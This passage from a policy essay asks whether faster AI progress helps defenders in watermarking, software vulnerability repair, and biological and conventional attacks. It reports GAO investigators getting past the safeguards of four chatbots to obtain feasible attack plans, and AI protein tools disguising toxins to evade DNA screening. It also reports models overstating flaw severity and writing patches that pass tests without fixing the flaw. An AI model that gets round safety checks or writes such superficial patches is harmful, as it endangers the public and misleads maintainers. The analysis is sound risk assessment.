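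The objection is strongest for text. Many people use AI to polish or translate their own work, the test doesn't measure how much they contributed, and they can't easily run it themselves. The objection is weaker for realistic images and video, since a mark on a generated news scene rarely harms anyone who wasn't trying to pass the scene off as real.

The main argument for the rule is that it helps against careless and casual deception. Many people who share fakes didn't make them, and many who do make them use a well-known app and don't try to hide it. If that app marks its output and the platform checks for marks, the platform can label those clips automatically, with very few false alarms, and its staff have more time for the rest. A legal duty also removes the commercial problem that OpenAI faced in 2024, because customers who dislike marks can't avoid them by switching to another large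 provider. OpenAI has since signed the code.

On balance, the rule seems worth having for images, audio and video, where it should reduce the number of unlabeled fakes with little burden on honest users. The benefit for text is more doubtful, and schools and employers should not punish anyone based on a watermark alone. Marking does very little to stop a determined criminal, whatever the type of content. Signed recordings help more, because an honest source can prove where they came from without the forger's cooperation.

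### Whether faster AI would help

A lack of model capability has not held back watermarks, or the signatures that Andreessen recommended in 2023. Aaronson proposed his watermark in 2022, OpenAI had a working one by about 2023, and Google put its own into use in 2024. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, but its marking duty did not apply until two years later, and even now the companies' detection tools don't have to work together. Anthropic now lists watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 3, from early 2024, though the mark on that model is unreliable when users change certain settings. The same technique also works on a model from November 2026.

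Advocates of speed can fairly say that faster progress does little harm to marking by companies that obey the law. Once a company has built a marking system, it can mark a new model's output from the first day, however soon the model follows the last one. AI coding tools might also help camera makers and platforms add C2PA support more quickly, although today's models can already do that kind of work.

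The problem is unmarked output. Faster frontier progress probably means that an open-weight generator able to make a convincing video of any event will arrive sooner, and criminals can use it without marks as soon as it does. The defense is widespread signing of real recordings, which has to wait until people replace their phones and platforms change how they handle uploads. When new generations of models arrive faster and this part of the defense lag stays almost the same, people are exposed for a larger share of the time. To shorten the lag, a government could require large platforms to preserve and display signed records, which would not take any new model.

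## Finding and repairing software flaws

A software company can often send a repair to millions of machines within days, whereas signed recordings won't become common until people replace their phones. Software is therefore the area where faster AI progress seems most likely to protect people from misuse.

AI has become far better at finding software flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test of that skill, language models' scores rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic adds that maintainers of open-source programs used to get mostly worthless reports from AI and now get good ones. However, these reports protect people only once someone acts on them.

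### From discovery to installation

Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use. Someone has to reproduce the flaw to confirm it is real, and judge how serious it is. If the finder doesn't own the program, they then report the flaw privately to its maintainer. The maintainer writes a patch, checks that it doesn't break anything else, and publishes a new version. Each hospital then has to install that version, which may mean testing it first and taking equipment out of service. A hospital remains exposed until it installs the new version, even if the AI system found the flaw long ago.

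People who find a software flaw customarily keep the details private for 90 days or, if a patch appears within that time, until about 45 days after the patch. Anthropic's May 2026 progress report, *Project Glasswing*, explains that the wait gives users time to update before attackers can exploit the flaw.

AI has shortened some of these steps much more than others. Searching for flaws now takes little human time, but judging their severity still takes a good deal, because models overstate it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. A volunteer with a few spare hours a week can't use these ratings to decide which reports to read first if nearly all of them are marked urgent.

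Models can also write patches, though the patches are not always good. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on repairing six serious and complicated flaws. The tests varied the accuracy of the instructions and the working method, which ranged from a single attempt to repeated attempts with automatic checks. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and caused no unwanted change in the program's behavior.

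Few patches met that standard. Some closed only part of the flaw, and others passed the tests without fixing its cause. Mierczuk and colleagues, who work for the security company 1Password, conclude that a highly automated process is currently more likely to cause new problems or hide an existing flaw than to fix a known one. They deliberately chose hard cases, so routine repairs probably go better, and both developers have since released stronger models. Still, a failed patch that looks finished can be worse than no patch, because the maintainer stops working on the problem.

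Who owns the code also affects how many flaws get repaired. In spring 2026 Anthropic released a tool that lets companies scan and repair their own programs. Within three weeks, they had patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model. Open-source maintainers had by then patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic found many of those with the much stronger Mythos Preview. Companies using the weaker model still made over twenty times as many repairs. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal process of private reporting.

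### Why attackers may gain before defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, built a simple model of what happens when both sides get better at searching. It counts zero days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Let *N* be the number of flaws in the defender's software, *A* the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's effort, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero days is

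min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed *N*. The rest is the share of all flaws the defender has missed.

If an attacker and a defender each find 10 of a program's 100 flaws, the defender has missed 90 percent, so the attacker can expect 9 of its 10 to be zero days. If better tools let each side find 50, the attacker can expect 25 zero days. The number falls to 9 again when each side finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. With equal effort, attackers do best when both sides can find half of the flaws.

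Two people who search a large stock of software flaws at random rarely find the same one, so early improvements in searching mostly give the attacker flaws that nobody else knows about. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, had used similar reasoning to argue that defenders gain little by searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe reply that the stock is finite, so once the defender has found most of it, the attacker keeps finding flaws that the defender already knows.

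If attackers gain most in the middle of the process, society might benefit from getting through that stage quickly. This is a better argument for speed than any its advocates made in 2023.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that no new flaws appear in the meantime, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed the first and last assumptions, and the basic pattern remained. Correlation even helps the defender, since two sides with similar tools tend to find the same flaws. Such overlap may already be occurring, as Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

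The assumption that no new flaws appear is less realistic, because programmers can add some with every new version. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to have a clear long-run advantage only if they can find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear. AI that checks code before release would help defenders do this, while flawed AI-written patches would make it harder.

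The model also treats discovery and repair as the same event, so a flaw loses its value to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. One can drop that simplification. Let *r* be the share of the flaws known to the defender that people have actually repaired on their machines. If each side finds *x* flaws, up to a maximum of *N*, the number that the attacker can use is

*x* × (1 − *r* × *x*/*N*)

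The table applies this to the program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | All known flaws repaired | 90% repaired | Half repaired | A fifth repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 90 | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 | 73.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 80 |

If defenders repair half or less of the flaws they find, the number attackers can exploit never falls, however good both sides become at searching. Moving quickly through the intermediate stage of AI progress therefore works only if defenders repair flaws as fast as they find them.

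### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best repair rates so far come from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025. It was the largest competition yet for building AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help, according to *SoK* (2026). For the final, the organizers hid 70 artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA reports that the seven teams' systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch and costing about $152 per successful task.

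DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives these results as 77 percent of flaws found and 61 percent patched. DARPA's results page gives 86 and 68 percent, which would fit the same counts out of 63 flaws. Both sets of figures are much higher than those from the semifinal a year earlier, in August 2024, when the systems found 37 percent and patched 25 percent, according to the results page.

The finalists patched 80 percent of the artificial flaws they found, well above the 50 percent at which the model starts to favor defenders. Advocates of speed can reasonably cite this as evidence that AI can repair flaws nearly as well as it can find them, and do so cheaply.

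The systems did less well on flaws that nobody had planted. They found 18 of these, 12 in Java programs and six in C, a language common in operating systems. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* notes that maintainers had meanwhile found and patched one of the C flaws themselves.

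For the artificial flaws, the contest also required teams only to produce a patch, not to persuade a volunteer to accept it or a hospital to install it.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026, covered software that people depend on every day. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. About 50 organizations had access to the model Mythos Preview in the first weeks, and Anthropic widened the project in June (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). From August, customers could get the results of scans by a newer model, Mythos 5, but could not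 use the model itself, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

By Anthropic's count, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This is some of the most direct evidence for acceleration, because the same organization repaired far more flaws with a stronger model. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into its next release.

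Open-source software was different because Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects itself and had to pass the results on to other people. The table compares its May figures, from its progress report and Coopersmith, with those on the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated in November.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Claude models, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 37,966 |
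| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that had led to a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number still waiting nearly tripled.

Garrity, who works at the security firm VulnCheck, produced a less favorable count from the public ledger in which Anthropic records the status of each finding. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he counted 217 fixed flaws, compared with 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, while Anthropic's total findings had grown by nearly 12,000.

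Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the two sets of figures against each other and found that both were right. VulnCheck counts findings that the ledger lists as fixed, whereas the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. By the broader count, fixes rose from 421 in early September to 629 in early November, so repairs were continuing when Garrity thought they had stalled. Even by that count, about seven in eight reported flaws have no known patch.

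The true repair rate is probably somewhat higher than one in eight, because many reports had only just gone out and some described flaws that weren't real. Cornelißen also points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

Much of the delay comes before maintainers learn of a flaw. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 findings and confirmed 6,009 as valid, but only 1,862 of the checked findings had reached maintainers. Anthropic calls human review the slowest step and admits that it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the flaws it has confirmed.

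In October Anthropic introduced an optional scanner that sends findings straight to maintainers who sign up, with no human review. That saves Anthropic's reviewers time but leaves maintainers more to check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 such reports. According to VulnCheck, of the 34 he has published, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. Since October 26, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public because of what it calls an "avalanche", in effect giving up secrecy for those flaws to save time.

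As early as May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average.

A much smaller project got better results by doing more of the checking itself. Cornelißen runs an AI search for flaws in open-source software that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects. His team checks every finding and attaches proof that the maintainer can reproduce. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the reported flaws, which matches the repair rate of the contest systems, but with real maintainers involved. Cornelißen has a reason to praise his own project, and he says that the checking limits how much it can report.

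### A record year for patches

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that over 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. Glasswing accounts for only a small part of this increase, most of which VulnCheck attributes to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

A steady share suggests that attackers have no use for most of the newly found flaws. If the share has held steady, though, attackers are using about twice as many recorded flaws as before, since 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400 and the same share of the 2025 total would be under 700. They would have found some of these anyway, but the totals don't show how many.

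Flaws that Anthropic found have a better record. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalog to the company and knew of only two that attackers had exploited, or 0.45 percent. Many of the 442 are recent, so attackers may exploit more of them, but the low rate so far fits Mosk's finding that attackers had not exploited the additional flaws that firms with early access disclosed.

Large companies have shown that they can turn discoveries into patches quickly. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Every customer then has to install those patches, any of which could disrupt something that was working.

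That risk attracted attention in November. Between the 11th and the 17th, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI, but the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

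Patching was officially found partly to blame for one outage, and it should not be blamed for the grounded flights. But hurried patching took down systems even at the NSA, which has more security expertise than almost any other organization. A hospital that tests a patch for some weeks before installing it isn't necessarily careless.

### When attackers get the same models

Early access helps defenders only until unmonitored users can run a comparable model. In October, Barry of the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used general benchmark scores to calculate an overall gap of about three months on December 3.

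Both estimates can be right, because a model may be better at general tasks than at hacking. Barry's estimate also appeared a week before the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model behind Raschka's figure, so the gap in cybersecurity may have narrowed since. Raschka measures the lag behind the best closed model available to the public, and the lag behind a model that its developer withholds is longer.

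Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its model's training to make the model less useful to attackers. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of what the new model would otherwise have gained. Anyone has been able to download the weights since November 4, and an attacker with enough skill could train the model on the missing material. Moonshot deserves some credit for giving up part of the score, but general progress added far more hacking ability than the company removed.

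If Barry's estimate also holds for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match its skills around October or November 2026. By November 2, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The comparison is slightly unfair, since Anthropic sent more than two-thirds of the reports after late May. Even so, patching open-source software seems to take longer than open-weight models take to catch up, as Gates claimed in August.

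### Saxe's case for wide access

Saxe argues that if attackers will soon have capable models whatever anyone does, restrictions mostly keep the tools from defenders. He thinks the important factors are who adopts a new capability, how, and how fast. He would make the best closed models widely available, monitor their use, and respond quickly to abuse. Attackers would avoid these models because of the monitoring and response, so defenders would have better tools than attackers.

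He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, although he accepts that attackers would use them. He warns that otherwise much of the democratic world may run its servers with models that the Chinese government indirectly controls, and he thinks that danger far outweighs the help to attackers. His argument concerns national security more than crime, and it assumes that American open-weight models would win back users from Chinese ones.

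Saxe argues that there is no emergency because AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for a few years without transforming crime. Reports from AI companies and Britain's cybersecurity agency also describe AI as mostly improving tactics that criminals already used. Bianco (2026), in *Should you care about an "AI slowdown"?*, describes a ransomware gang that uses language models to speed up its attacks in Japan, where ransomware incidents rose by nearly 5 percent in the first half of 2026. This fits Saxe's description fairly well, since the gang is using AI to commit a familiar crime faster.

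Saxe's case is persuasive for organizations that have their own security staff. Hugging Face could investigate its July break-in with an open-weight model, and Mozilla could act on everything Mythos Preview found in Firefox. His case is much weaker for open-source maintainers. He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers. That is true of the people who can search for flaws, but only a handful of people can approve a patch to any one program. If thousands more defenders scan the same code, those few will receive many reports of the same flaw. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* described maintainers as under more stress than ever when the project began, partly because of AI-generated reports, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed.

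Wide access would help maintainers more if the tools sorted reports reliably and wrote patches that needed little checking. A stronger model might do both, which is the best reason to want one sooner. Mierczuk and colleagues' results suggest that models from the first half of 2026 could not yet do this, at least for difficult flaws.

Systems that people rarely update are a harder problem, because better patches don't help them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about "trailing-edge" organizations, which are slow to adopt new technology and defenses. Even flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to a Moody's finding that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. A surge of discoveries can leave organizations that update late or never worse off, because publishing a fix also shows attackers that the older version has a flaw.

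Saxe's partial answer is for defenders to use AI to fix the ordinary weaknesses that let intruders into most networks, such as outdated software, accounts with more privileges than they need, and logins that require only a password. Several of these fixes protect an organization even if it is behind on its patches, and they need only today's models.

Bianco, who writes for the security group Cisco Talos, agrees about the basics and concludes that slowing AI development would neither help nor harm cybersecurity much. He thinks new models now bring only incremental gains, which is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's tenfold increase or Kimi's jump from 33 to 81 percent on a hacking test. He also thinks defenders have not yet learned to use the models they have, and the number of reports still waiting for a patch strongly supports this.

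Faster AI progress helps software defenders in proportion to how much they can repair. Microsoft or Mozilla can put a stronger model to use within weeks. A volunteer maintainer mostly gets a longer list of flaws to fix, and a clinic with old equipment gets more updates that it may not be able to install. Both would probably benefit more from a few extra months between models than from the next model, unless that model is much better at writing patches than at finding flaws. In August Anthropic promised $35 million in credits for open-source security work. If those credits only pay for more AI scanning, maintainers will still lack people to check the results, which is their greatest shortage.

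## Biological weapons and other physical attacks

A new disease takes much longer to defend against than a software flaw. Doctors have to notice the outbreak, which may take weeks if the first patients seem to have flu. Researchers then have to identify the pathogen, design a vaccine or drug, and test it on volunteers. These trials are needed largely because a faulty vaccine, unlike a faulty software patch, can't be removed once a patient has received it. Factories then have to produce the vaccine or drug, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Defense against bombs and sabotage is also slow, because barriers, guards and spare equipment protect only the sites where someone has paid to put them.

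Attackers also face physical limits. Building a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. AI models mainly supply information, so the danger depends on how far information alone gets an attacker. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more someone can do with an AI model than without one.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone got safety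 training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no instruction in laboratory technique. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions.

The five tasks imitated the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, kept human cells alive, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a virus and measured RNA. The virus is used in gene therapy and is not known to cause disease. Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the result mainly by how many people finished the middle three tasks.

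Four people with AI finished them (5.2 percent), compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). On individual tasks the AI group usually did a little better. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were about 80 and 63 percent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also mastered cell culture about six days sooner.

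The trial could detect only a very large effect, so this result doesn't prove that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but few did. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have made novices much less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

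To get a better estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. Most likely, AI gave a modest benefit, mainly by helping people start the tasks and get further through them, with little sign that it helped them finish.

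Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think less of the models' help, while the other group became more confident that AI would have helped them. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials and didn't have to combine the steps into one project. But the models were from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

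### How much has changed since 2025

One popular explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get from laboratory work and can't easily get from text. YouTube's popularity fits this, since a video can show how to handle a flask. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) went back to the participants' conversations with the models and found another cause, which was that the models often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed this too, particularly in the DNA assembly task, where the AI group asked for materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

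This makes the trial less reassuring, because later models make fewer of these mistakes. In one example from the reanalysis, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method, while a 2026 model got both right. Only a new laboratory trial can show whether better advice leads to more success, but tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that relying on attackers' inexperience is a weak security strategy, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The Cambridge trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. But about 94 percent of all participants never finished the main sequence, even with a stocked laboratory that a lone attacker wouldn't have.

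AI helps more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and recognize bad answers. If so, trials with novices underestimate how much AI would help a disaffected biology graduate, who is probably the greater worry.

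A later trial supports a weaker conclusion than the one its report draws. Before releasing its open model Beam, the company Reflection had novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, and compared the help they got from Beam with the help they got from Moonshot's model Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material uplift, citing the small number of participants and one significant outlier. But those limitations only justify calling the trial inconclusive. Comparing the two models can also show only whether releasing Beam adds to the risk from Kimi K3, not how much either adds to ordinary research. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

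Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for existing weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

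Anthropic's lower bar for adding safeguards doesn't contradict the Cambridge trial. A company can reasonably add them before anyone has shown that novices succeed in a laboratory, because that proof might not come until there is an attack. But Anthropic's safeguards protect only its models, and open-weight models trail the frontier by months.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biological defense can sometimes begin before a disease appears. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, whose software compares each order with known dangerous sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes this step as a key choke point because it is where a design on a computer becomes physical material.

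Microsoft researchers Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann investigated whether AI could get dangerous designs past the screening software. AI tools can change a protein's sequence while preserving its structure, and perhaps its function, much as a student might paraphrase a copied essay to fool a plagiarism checker. In Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz explains that the tools could disguise toxic proteins this way.

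*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, Science, October 2025) found that thousands of redesigned variants passed existing screening systems undetected. The researchers then worked with the makers of the screening software on updates, which went to DNA suppliers worldwide. In a second trial, according to GlobalSpec, the updated tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences.

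A 3 percent miss rate would be excellent for a spam filter but is harder to accept for toxins. It is also hard to tell how much danger that rate represents. The researchers used only computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have worked as proteins. Toxins also don't spread from person to person as viruses do.

This is the clearest case in biology of defenders acting first, largely because the defense was software. A few makers of screening tools could fix the flaw for many suppliers without treating patients or running a clinical trial. The people who found the flaw worked directly with those who could fix it, which most people who find open-source flaws can't do. They also had time, since *The Paraphrase Project*, a page about the work, lists a first technical report dated October 27, 2023, almost two years before the Science paper.

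The case partly supports the claim that AI helps defenders, since the same design tools produced both the threat and the examples used to test the fix. It doesn't show that faster progress would have helped. The tools already existed, and if much better ones had arrived every few months, the team would have had to keep starting over.

Screening also has gaps that no update can close. A buyer with a benchtop synthesis machine can make DNA without placing an order. James Diggans, one of the paper's authors, said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that the answer is several layers of control, including checks by equipment makers on their customers. A White House policy, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, now requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop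 machines only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The requirement leaves out buyers with no federal funding, who presumably include most criminals, unless certified suppliers come to dominate the market.

Wong and Tee (2026), in *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, ask whether safeguards are developing fast enough to deal with such viruses. The updated software recognizes disguised versions of known dangerous proteins, but a design unrelated to any of them would be harder to catch.

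### Chatbots and conventional attacks

Most terrorists have never needed biological weapons. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether four popular AI services would help plan more ordinary attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced feasible plans, two for mass-casualty bombings and two for attacks on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours.

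Safeguards responded in all four tests by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO is concerned that the services combined existing information into a workable plan within hours, when a person might have needed weeks or months.

That comparison is GAO's estimate, as the summary describes no control group that tried the same thing with a search engine. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the investigators ran the experiment only once with each service. Four successes in four attempts show that the safeguards could be beaten, but not how often an ordinary user would beat them. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

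The Cambridge trial is a reason not to equate a good plan with a successful attack. But the gap between the two is probably narrower for shootings, which demand much less skill than producing a virus. The cases reported so far fit this. ABC News reports that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, according to the authorities, while users in Yemen failed when they tried to build missiles with an AI company's model.

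Organized groups use AI as well. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said it began using AI years ago. She describes AI as part of the group's combat and daily operations. These interviews are better evidence that terrorists want AI than a simulated plot is, though former members' accounts can't easily show how many more people the group has killed because of it.

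Other specialists expect less dramatic effects. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts "cumulative rather than revolutionary" change, with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. However, chatbots are now cheap and fairly reliable, so that preference may be a reason to expect more use of AI in simple attacks.

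An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much attention as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The case for this is good because, although a conventional attack will usually kill far fewer people than an epidemic could, many more people can carry out a conventional attack.

Better AI can recognize a suspicious series of questions, and companies that run closed models can report the user to the police, but no company is watching an attacker who uses an open-weight model. Better AI also does little to protect a crowded building or a substation. A government can pay for barriers and spare transformers at the most important sites, but it can't protect every place where people gather.

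### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. The paper examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

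Stephen Casper, one of its four authors, defined a major event in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* It must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on frontier AI use the same thresholds. He expects the first such event to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

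That prediction is broad, since it excludes only closed models that are well protected or not at the frontier. But if Casper is right, the outcome depends largely on safeguards and release decisions, which a company controls however fast it progresses. Speed could still contribute to mistakes, because a company under pressure to ship its next model has less time to get either right.

The pre-mortem covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so the bombings and shootings in GAO's tests fall outside it. A car bomb planned with a chatbot could pass the threshold of 50 deaths or injuries and still not match any of the paper's predictions.

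### How much time faster science saves

Zuckerberg treats biology separately from the rest of his strategy. He expects scientific progress to be the long-run answer to the risks science creates. Vaccines are the natural test of this, and the response to COVID-19 is the quickest large-scale example. The table shows how long each stage took for Moderna's vaccine in the United States, from the publication of the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, to emergency authorization on December 18.

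| Stage | Days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vaccine's genetic sequence | 2 | 1% |
| Preparing the first doses and starting human trials | 63 | 18% |
| From the first human dose to the start of the main trial | 133 | 39% |
| Main trial, up to the application | 126 | 37% |
| Regulator's review | 18 | 5% |
| Total | 342 | 100% |

The design took two days, without any of today's AI models, so a perfect AI designer would have saved less than 1 percent of the total time. If it had also halved the 63 days of preparation, the vaccine would have arrived about 34 days sooner, a saving of a tenth. Most of the remaining time was spent waiting for things that computers cannot speed up, such as the gap between two doses, the body's immune response, and enough infections among volunteers to show whether the vaccine worked.

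This comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because the two days depended on years of earlier research into coronaviruses and this type of vaccine. For other diseases, scientists still lack a design that works. They have known the genome of HIV since the 1980s and still have no vaccine. An AI system that found one would save decades, even if the trials took just as long. AI could also search existing drugs for one that works against a new disease, and a drug with a known safety record can skip some of the early testing. These are the best reasons to think faster science will eventually protect people.

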